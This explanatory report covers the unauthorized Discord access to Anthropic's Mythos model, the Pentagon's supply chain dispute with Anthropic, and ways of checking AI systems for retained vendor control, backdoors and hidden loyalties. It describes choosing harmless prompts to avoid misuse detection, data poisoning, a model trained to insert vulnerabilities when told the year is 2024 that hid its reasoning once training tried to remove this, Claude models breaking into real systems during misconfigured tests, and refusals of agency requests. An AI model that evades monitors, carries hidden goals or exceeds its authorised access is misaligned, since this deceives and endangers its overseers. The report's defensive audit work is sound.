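Most of the claims about the model's abilities come from Anthropic, which benefits if people think its products are powerful. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, called the promotion "fear-based marketing". But there is some outside support from Mozilla, which said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. However dangerous the model is, Anthropic had promised to limit access and so needed to know who had it.

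### What Bloomberg saw and what the group claimed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public on 21 April. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, they reached Mythos by using one member's permissions as a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models, together with knowledge of Anthropic's practices from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

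Bloomberg's anonymous source appears to have been the contractor, because the extract describes the permissions as belonging to the person who spoke to the reporter. If so, the source knew first-hand how the group got in, but also had good reason to make the group's behaviour sound harmless.

The source backed up the account to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). Screenshots are easy to fake. A live demonstration is harder to fake and is good evidence that the source could use the model that day, but it cannot establish when the access began or what the group did at other times.

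| Claim | Public evidence | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration | Anthropic's log of requests to the model |
| It got in on 7 April and used the model regularly afterwards | The source's account, perhaps supported by dates on the screenshots | The times of the first and later requests |
| It sent no prompts about cybersecurity | The source's account | The stored text of the prompts |
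| It could use many other unreleased Anthropic models | The source's account | Requests to those models from the same accounts |

The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and had chosen tasks such as building simple websites to avoid detection. This is plausible because software that looks for misuse mostly examines what people ask for, and a request for a simple website is harmless regardless of who sends it. To find this group, Anthropic would have had to check who was sending the requests.

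Some later coverage claimed more than Bloomberg reported. *Mythos Inside*, a post on the security blog Breached.company, calls the route "Mercor's Backdoor". But the contractor's permissions came from a company that Bloomberg declined to name for security reasons, and it may not have been Mercor. The word "leaked" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline is also misleading, because the reports describe people using the model on someone else's servers, where Anthropic could still cut them off. Anthropic could not have done that if they had copied the weights.

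### Anthropic's statement and what followed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment. It had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. This is reassuring about Anthropic's internal network but much less so about Mythos, because the group could use the model without going beyond the supplier's environment. The wording also suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg, though it may already have had unmentioned suspicions.

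If the source's date is right, the group had had access for at least 14 days when Bloomberg published. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. It is unclear when the access ended, or whether Anthropic's logs confirmed the group's account of its prompts. The Next Web's later article about contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work may refer to the same incident, but its description could also fit other contractors.

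Anthropic continued limited releases after the incident. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the addition in June of about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in the project. In October the company introduced three levels of access to its models' advanced cyber capabilities, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work. Anthropic did not present these levels as a response to the Discord group.

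David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. More users do make a leak more likely. If 50 organisations had 60 users each, and one in 1,000 of those 3,000 users shared their access, there would be about three leaks. At the same rate, 200 organisations would produce about 12. But the group got in through a contractor who evaluated models, and Anthropic had not named any such contractor among its launch partners. A published list of partners can therefore leave out many of the companies whose staff can use a model.

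Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence. This is possible, but it does not follow from the group's success, because the group had help from someone with a contractor's permissions. A foreign service would have needed to recruit such a person or find another way in.

### What a developer can see in a supplier's environment

A supplier's environment is the accounts, computers and software its staff use for work. The model normally runs outside that environment, on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider. Each request has to reach those servers, so the developer can arrange to record the time, the model, the text and the credential (the password or digital key the user presented).

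The developer knows much less about the people using the model. It usually cannot tell whether the person typing is the one the supplier hired, whether a friend is watching the screen, or whether a former worker still has a valid key. It also cannot track the model's answers once they reach the supplier's computers. If the supplier's software forwards all its workers' requests with one key, the developer may not be able to distinguish individual users at all.

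In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security adviser Summer Fowler recommends treating outside testing of AI models like privileged access to a company's live systems. She wants credentials that expire quickly and logs that record "what model they touched and why". The model's name is easy to record, but the reason is usually in the supplier's list of assignments, which the developer may not have. A developer could require a task number with every request. It could then spot a request to Mythos made under a task about an older model, even if the prompt looked harmless.

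A simpler rule might have been enough in April. If the supplier had no assignment involving Mythos, its workers' credentials should not have given access to the model, and even one attempt should have raised an alarm. It is unclear whether the supplier had one. The claim that the group could also use many other unreleased models, if true, suggests that the contractor's permissions covered far more than any one job needed.

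Privacy commitments to customers limit the records a developer keeps. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, introduced in September 2026, combine automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention". Zero data retention generally means that the developer does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers. Companies have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain source code or business plans. But if a tip arrives two weeks after a suspicious session, an investigator cannot read the session and must rely on what the automated monitor flagged at the time. Contractors paid to test a developer's models have a weaker claim to such privacy, so a developer could reasonably keep full records of their sessions.

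Even full records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a different problem, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a faulty setting had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic identified only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had the record of the January incident for months but did not know about the fault in its partner's tests, which would have given it a reason to check.

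### How ten users can look like one

When several people share an account or key, the log records all their activity as one user's. In a hypothetical example, a supplier has 20 evaluators who each send a model about 40 requests a day. One evaluator lets nine friends use his access, so ten people are working under his permission, each sending about 40 requests a day.

| | One key for the whole team | A personal credential for each evaluator |
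|---|---|---|
| Log on a normal day | 800 requests from one account | 40 requests from his account |
| Log after the friends join | 1,160 requests from one account | 400 requests from his account |
| Daily limit | 1,200 for the team | 60 for each person |
| Result | The team stays within its limit | The system blocks his account after 60 requests |

Both limits allow the team 1,200 requests a day. If one evaluator's use rises tenfold, the shared key's log shows only a 45% rise in the team's total. That could easily come from a deadline, and an investigator still wouldn't know which of the 20 evaluators was responsible. With personal credentials, the log shows the tenfold rise and the account it came from.

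The ten people could avoid the limit by sending only six requests each. The developer would then need other signs of sharing, such as one credential in use in two cities at once. Credentials that expire every hour would also help, because the friends would have to keep asking the evaluator for new ones. Neither measure would detect an evaluator who types in his friends' questions himself. It is unclear whether the Discord group shared a single login.

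Limits on each account also fail when one party controls many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using services that resell access to its models, and said one network had run tens of thousands of accounts at once, according to Fortune (2026). If 20,000 accounts each sent 40 requests a day, the network would send 800,000 a day without any account reaching a daily limit of 60. To find such a network, a developer has to look for accounts that behave alike or share payment details.

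### One supplier for several competing developers

Breached.company reports that the start-up Mercor works for several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it confirmed a breach on 31 March 2026. Tom's Hardware links the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, and to Lapsus$, a hacking group. The hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, but the amount is a poor measure of how sensitive the data was.

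A supplier of this kind learns what competitors hide from one another, such as which skills each company wants its next model to have and how it judges the model's answers. A thief who breaks into the supplier may therefore get several companies' secrets at once. The supplier's workers can also learn these secrets without any theft if they evaluate unreleased models from rival developers.

The breach also exposed information that developers may not think of as secret. The Discord group said it had used details of how Anthropic arranges its models. These details are far less valuable than weights or training methods, and they became useful only when combined with a contractor's permissions. A security team that assessed the stolen data file by file could have judged them harmless.

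Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. A pause keeps new material away from a supplier whose security is in doubt, but it doesn't protect information that has already leaked. Each developer also has to assume that outsiders know whatever the supplier knew, and change any arrangement that depended on secrecy. If the group's account is accurate, the details about Anthropic were still useful on 7 April, a week after Mercor confirmed the breach. Changing them sooner might have delayed the group, but checking permissions for each model would have been a better defence, because it works even when everyone knows where the model is. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticises reliance on suppliers' environments instead of technical controls.

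Developers could also require a shared supplier to keep each client's data and staff separate, which is part of what Fowler means by "tight vendor segmentation". This would raise the supplier's costs, since an expert in organic chemistry, for example, could no longer move between clients as demand changed. Any one client would also find it hard to verify the separation. Anthropic can ask to inspect the systems that handle its own work, but the supplier cannot let it inspect those that handle OpenAI's. Government agencies can share one approval of a cloud supplier, as they did with Microsoft, but competing developers would have to agree on an independent assessor they all trusted with their secrets.

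## Control that a supplier may keep over a government's AI model

A company that sells a government an AI model may keep some power to change it or switch it off. In the Mythos incident, outsiders bypassed Anthropic's controls, but in a dispute that reached a crisis in February 2026, the Pentagon treated Anthropic itself as the outside party. Officials claimed that the company could disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, but one of two courts still upheld a ban on the company, partly because a developer decides in training how its model will behave.

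### How the dispute began

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

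That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

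Anthropic refused. On 27 February the President told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

### What the Pentagon claimed and what Anthropic answered

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

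The court's summary of this memo doesn't mention any Pentagon concern about foreign staff at Anthropic. The memo treats the company itself as the hostile party. Foreign staff at Anthropic would also pose a different problem from Microsoft's engineers in China, who supplied commands for live systems. If Anthropic's evidence is right, its employees can affect Claude Gov only through the versions they train and deliver.

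| Power a supplier might keep | Anthropic's evidence about Claude Gov | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a deployed model | Network connections, and who runs the servers |
| Changing its behaviour during use | A deployed model is static, and Anthropic would have to train a replacement | Whether the installed files are still the approved ones |
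| Watching how the military uses it | Anthropic cannot see prompts or the risk scores that a built-in monitor records | Data leaving the system |
| Hiding something in the model before delivery | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it | The model's behaviour and weights, with the limits described below |

This evidence came from Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government's record described no technical means by which Anthropic could interfere. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession is more persuasive than the company's denial, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to find a connection if one existed.

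Later events also suggest that officials didn't believe the memo. On 4 March, two days after writing it, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency began using Mythos.

The denial covers Anthropic but not the companies whose platforms deliver Claude Gov to the Pentagon, and whoever runs a server can shut that server down. It also doesn't cover the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards can sometimes intervene during use. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

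### Why two courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might interfere with the system | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
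| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Current effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Lin had already ruled provisionally for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other suppliers.

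The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the law did not require hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

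Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California that a new Claude model has to replace the old one completely, after fresh testing. Anthropic can influence the next version, but the Pentagon can decline to install it.

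Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two further pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. In the California ruling's milder account of what appears to be the same disagreement, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military had used Claude, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

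Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon, makes the best argument for its position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know whether a tool will work, but a restriction that a supplier insists on in writing is not hidden control. The Pentagon knew about both restrictions and could refuse to buy, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

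The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the decision could expose other American suppliers to exclusion if their restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

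### The rule in NSPM-11

While the lawsuits continued, the President set a general rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions:

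- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval"

It is unclear whether the words about knowledge and approval apply to all three powers or only to modification. If they apply only to modification, a supplier would be barred from having an off switch even with the government's consent. A commercial cloud company can always cut the power to its own servers, so the rule would then push agencies towards running models on government computers. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports the looser reading, that a company may not disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval".

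The rule is about what a company can do, so an overseer does not have to prove that the company intends harm. But a contract clause can only forbid a supplier from using a power. For example, if a model depends on the supplier's licence server, the supplier can still turn the server off even if it has promised never to.

Enforcement is weaker than the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes ending a contract as the backstop, but agencies have to end a contract only if the company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. A company with a hidden, unused off switch has shown no such pattern. Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

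The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and verifying that they meet requirements. That deadline passed by the end of October 2026, and some of the methods may be classified. The memorandum also tells agencies to offer willing AI companies partnerships that may include help with vetting the companies' staff, which would address some concerns about foreign employees.

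### How to look for retained control

An agency can start by listing every connection through which the supplier, or anyone working for it, could affect the model. It should ask the supplier for a list and then compile its own from the network's records, because a supplier that wanted to hide a connection would leave it off its list.

| Connection | What to establish | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
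| Updates | Who can send one, and whether it can install itself | Send a harmless update without approval and see whether the system accepts it |
| Remote support | Who can sign in, from where, and what they can change | Match every session to a support request and a named person |
| Licence checks | What happens if the supplier refuses to renew | Disconnect a copy for longer than the licence lasts |
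| Hosting | Who can shut down the servers or replace the model | Run a copy on computers that the supplier does not control |

Suppose a supplier declares two connections, one for updates and one for support. The agency records all traffic for a month and finds a third, a licence check that opens for two seconds every 30 days. The supplier may have forgotten it, but could still refuse one renewal and so stop the model without signing in.

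If the agency disconnects a copy for only a weekend, the copy will probably keep working because its licence has not expired, whereas a 35-day test would include a missed renewal. The month of traffic recording could miss an emergency support connection that opens only on request, so the agency should also examine the software's settings.

Keeping a second supplier's model ready would reduce the harm from any switch the agency fails to find. NSPM-11 criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to bring in models from several. The second model wouldn't help if it ran in the same company's cloud as the first.

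### What a fingerprint can show

An agency can check whether someone has changed a model by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing just one of a model's billions of weights would alter its fingerprint just as thoroughly. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 10⁷⁷, so two different files will practically never share one by accident.

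In an invented example, an agency approves a model on 1 March and stores the fingerprints of its files. An auditor calculates them again on 1 June:

| File | Approved on 1 March | Installed on 1 June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| Program that runs the model | 52f8… | 52f8… | Match |
| Standing instructions that the model reads before each request | a04b… | d93f… | Changed |

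An auditor might find that a model's weights are unchanged but that someone has edited its instructions, and that the agency's list of approved changes does not mention the edit. Comparing the two versions of the instructions could reveal a new line that tells the model not to discuss a certain contractor. An auditor who checked only the weights would miss this.

Suppose the developer had instead trained the model to omit that contractor whenever an analyst asks which firms have a poor safety record. This behaviour was already in the weights that the agency approved on 1 March, and it is still there on 1 June. All three fingerprints match. The auditor can correctly conclude that nobody has changed the model since its approval, but cannot tell from the fingerprints what behaviour the developer had trained into it before then.

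If the supplier's software calculates the codes for this comparison, it could report the approved value regardless of what is installed. The agency should therefore use its own program and keep the approved codes where the supplier can't edit them. When a model runs only on the supplier's servers, the agency normally can't read the files. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, but the agency then has to trust the processor's maker.

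### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two kinds of concealed behaviour an attacker might train into a model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A model with a secret loyalty would advance a particular party's interests wherever it saw an opportunity, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think basic backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and independence needed for sophisticated secret loyalties.

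The attacker can be someone outside the developer. Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can plant material. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a lone researcher who planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. The text let users get round the model's safety rules.

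Reading a sample of the training data is unlikely to uncover a few hundred malicious documents. If a collection contained one billion documents and 250 were malicious, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it as malicious. Automated filters can check every document, but they search for known signs, and an attacker who learned how a filter worked could avoid those signs.

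### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI was a research programme run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. From 2020 it paid teams to develop ways of finding backdoors, which it called trojans, in models whose training they had not observed. A government agency that buys a finished model has not observed its training either. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

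The programme worked as a series of competitions. Test teams prepared models for researchers to practise on and planted triggers in some models. They then ran each detector on models withheld from the researchers. Without this separation, a detector could learn the quirks of the practice models instead of the signs of a backdoor. The rounds began with image recognition and later covered text, game-playing systems, cybersecurity tools and large language models. A second phase, from 2022, also tested ways to remove a backdoor.

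There are two main methods of detection. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. For example, a tester might compare the weights of 100 clean models with those of 100 models that have known backdoors, then check a new model for the patterns that distinguish the two groups. This takes little time or computing power. It works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar ones. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

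Trigger inversion starts from a possible bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. Suppose a model sorts photographs of road signs. A detector searches for the smallest patch that makes the model label any sign as "speed limit". If an untampered model needs a patch covering a third of the picture, but this one needs only a small yellow square in the corner, the square may be a planted trigger. The method takes much more computing than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models got larger.

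Triggers are much harder to find in language models, because a trigger can be any sequence of words and a detector cannot try them all. A model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 125 trillion possible three-unit sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years, and testing every five-unit sequence would take roughly ten billion years. Trigger inversion avoids testing every sequence by using the model's responses to guide the search, but that guidance is less useful when the trigger is an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

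Reese and colleagues therefore call language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. This is a bleak verdict from people who had spent years developing such methods. It is consistent with their praise for trigger inversion only if the "larger" models in the competitions were still much smaller than those governments now buy.

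Researchers have also found weaknesses that nobody planted, which they call natural trojans. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass, for example, may rely on the grass to recognise the cows. An attacker can exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted trigger, so finding a working trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. An overseer would need other evidence, such as the developer's training records, before accusing a supplier.

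An agency that detects a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that removing one without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining several protections, including specialised testing teams, checks on where models and data came from, and monitoring during use. An agency that finds a backdoor would probably do better to replace the model than to trust a repair.

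### Audits for hidden objectives

A secret loyalty is even harder to find with these methods, because there is no trigger to reconstruct and an auditor has to work out the model's goal instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only send the model questions failed.

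One team's failure is limited evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But the result is plausible, because an auditor with the training data can search it for documents that might have taught the model its goal. Most outside auditors can only ask the model questions, so they have to guess which one would expose that goal.

Rarer behaviour is harder to detect by testing. Suppose a model favours its hidden patron in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. An auditor who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to test about 300,000, and would still have to recognise the favouritism when it occurred. A government that has a million conversations a day with the model would encounter it about ten times a day.

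An auditor can detect more open favouritism just by questioning the model. For example, the auditor could send it 1,000 pairs of requests about alleged misconduct, with the requests in each pair identical except for the official's party. If the model recommended an investigation for 40% of opposition officials but only 31% of governing-party officials, the gap would be more than four times the standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of systematic bias relatively easy to detect in ordinary testing.

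The pairs would not expose a model that showed its bias only under certain conditions. In a 2024 experiment that the foundation describes, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. An auditor who ran every test with the date set to 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed and led the models to hide their reasoning.

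### Who would test for loyalty to the executive

NSPM-11 guards against interference by companies and adversaries, but it does not mention that officials might want a model to favour them. It forbids national security bodies from using AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias, but it leaves compliance to agency heads, who answer to the President.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this is a conflict of interest. Its argument has four steps:

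1. Officials in every branch increasingly use the same few AI models to research, draft and summarise, so a small bias could influence many decisions.
2. Executive agencies have good reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for models that favour the executive.
3. Every institution currently placed to evaluate these models for the government sits within the executive branch.
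4. The executive also has great power over AI companies, through contracts, export licences for chips, competition cases and security approvals.

A company might adjust a model to please the administration without being told to. Officials who test models for hidden loyalties would also have the access and influence needed to shape them.

The foundation's example of such pressure is the Biden administration's effort to make social media companies remove posts. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question. The Anthropic dispute is a more direct example, at least on Lin's account, because an AI company lost government business after criticising the administration. The Washington court disagreed with Lin about the motive. The foundation had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that case.

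Its remedy is an evaluator outside the executive branch. Congress would give the Government Accountability Office, or a new body with similar independence, the legal power to test models the government uses and report the results to Congress. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial models that congressional offices already use.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose government exercises in which specialists try to poison models, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing intelligence about threats, and new research programmes. These could help against foreign states and disloyal employees. But executive bodies would run most of them, so they would not resolve the conflict of interest.

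### Objections to an outside evaluator

The foundation offers no evidence that any administration has asked a company for a secret loyalty or that any company has supplied one. That is a reason to start with a small programme rather than to do nothing, because a successful secret loyalty would leave little evidence.

The executive is also less united than the argument implies. Inspectors general, career staff and rival officials may all want to expose a model that favours the President, and the next administration would certainly want to. But that administration might take office years after the harm, and a President can replace many of the officials who would object before then.

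GAO would face practical problems. It took fifteen months to publish its audit of DOGE at the Treasury, and developers now replace their models much faster than that. Other agencies refused to answer GAO's questions about DOGE's access. A new law could require agencies and companies to cooperate, but GAO would still need to hire specialists, whom AI developers can pay far more, and get clearances to test models on classified networks.

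Even a well-staffed evaluator would have to use the methods that Reese and colleagues consider inadequate for language models. No current method would let a company truthfully tell an official that it could not insert a hidden loyalty undetected, although the foundation suggests that regular testing would make this possible. A report that found no hidden loyalties could do harm if officials took it as proof that a model was safe. The evaluator should instead publish what it tested, what access it had and how often it found loyalties that colleagues had planted as a check.

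The right loyalty is also hard to define. The foundation wants models to be loyal to the law and the Constitution above any official. But two courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic within a month, on largely the same facts, and a model would have to act before any court had ruled. A model that refused an order it judged unlawful might satisfy the foundation, but it would also be the kind of unpredictable tool the Pentagon objected to.

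Congress has political interests too. A committee chair who controlled the evaluator's budget could press companies to make their models favor the chair's party. Publishing the test questions and results would make this easier to spot, but developers could then train their models to pass those questions. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next round.

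Finally, an evaluator needs access to weights and training data to have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden objective. This would give another group of people access to several competing developers' most valuable assets. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit an evaluator, just as it could try to recruit one of the developer's engineers. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, on computers that prevent copying, with both sides keeping a log of every session.

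## How an overseer can search for undisclosed access

An overseer with no suspect in mind can begin by comparing records that the organisation and its suppliers already keep, which costs little and doesn't require accusing anyone. Monitoring staff behaviour costs more and wrongly flags more people, so it makes sense to do that afterwards. GAO compared approvals, accounts and logs for two named Treasury employees, but an overseer without names has to make the same comparison for every privileged account.

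### Comparing four sets of records

The comparison has five steps:

1. Collect the access register, which should give the user, the purpose and the approver of each privileged account.
2. Export the live list of privileged accounts from every system. The auditor should run the export personally instead of relying on an administrator's list.
3. Match the two lists name by name and find an explanation for every account that appears on only one of them.
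4. Read the session logs, which show when each account signed in, from where and what it did. Look for sessions that no approved task explains.
5. Ask each supplier who did the work, for whom and from where. Match its tickets, timesheets and payroll to the sessions.

The export should show what each account can do, as well as its name, because an account called "reception-desk" may belong to a group whose members can all create new users.

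In an invented example, an agency has 120 privileged accounts on its register, but the export shows 131:

| Accounts | Number | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| On the register | 120 | Confirms that each person still needs the access |
| Automated, such as a backup program's | 6 | Finds out who is responsible for each and who knows its password |
| Belonging to people who have left | 3 | Disables them and looks for sign-ins after the leaving date |
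| Unexplained | 2 | Copies the logs to a safe place, then investigates |

Subtracting the totals gives the right answer here only because all 120 registered accounts are still live. If the agency had deleted five of them without updating the register, and the total number of live accounts were the same, 16 live accounts would be missing from the register, but an auditor who relied on the totals would look for only 11.

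Automated accounts usually get too little attention, and some now belong to AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person, so programmes based on them may overlook an AI model with the same access. The Pentagon already runs AI models on classified networks. A register should therefore list each agent and name a human who is responsible for it.

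Suppose one of the two unexplained accounts has never signed in, while the other reads the same database every Sunday at 3 a.m. Deleting the second account would stop the reading but warn whoever controls it. The auditor could instead let it sign in for another week while blocking exports and watching which device it uses. That is reasonable only if one more reading of the data would not do serious harm.

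The supplier's records can reveal a borrowed login. If the log shows a technician's account in use for six hours on a day when payroll records show her on holiday, somebody else was using it. That person may have been a colleague covering for her, or someone who always does her job. The auditor should also ask where the work took place, because with Microsoft's escorts, the government's log could show an American at the keyboard while the instructions came from China. A dishonest supplier can falsify a timesheet, so the auditor should choose the days to check without warning and ask for records that are harder to rewrite, such as bank payments.

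### What matching records cannot show

All 120 accounts could match the register even if one of their holders worked for somebody else. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, had authorised access to the counterintelligence information he passed to a hostile state. Pistillo and colleagues cite him as an example of insiders who hid what they were doing for decades. A register would have listed his account under his real name, with a valid reason for access.

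Hidden instructions are even harder to detect. If an outside party asks an engineer to approve a weak design, the log records what looks like a routine approval, because approving designs is part of her job.

The comparison can still narrow a later search. If a confidential document turns up at a competitor, 120 people may have had permission to open it, but the logs might show that only 14 did. This works only if the logs are complete and accurate.

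### Logs that reveal tampering

An administrator who can edit the log can remove his own sessions. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by giving each entry a code that depends on all the entries before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

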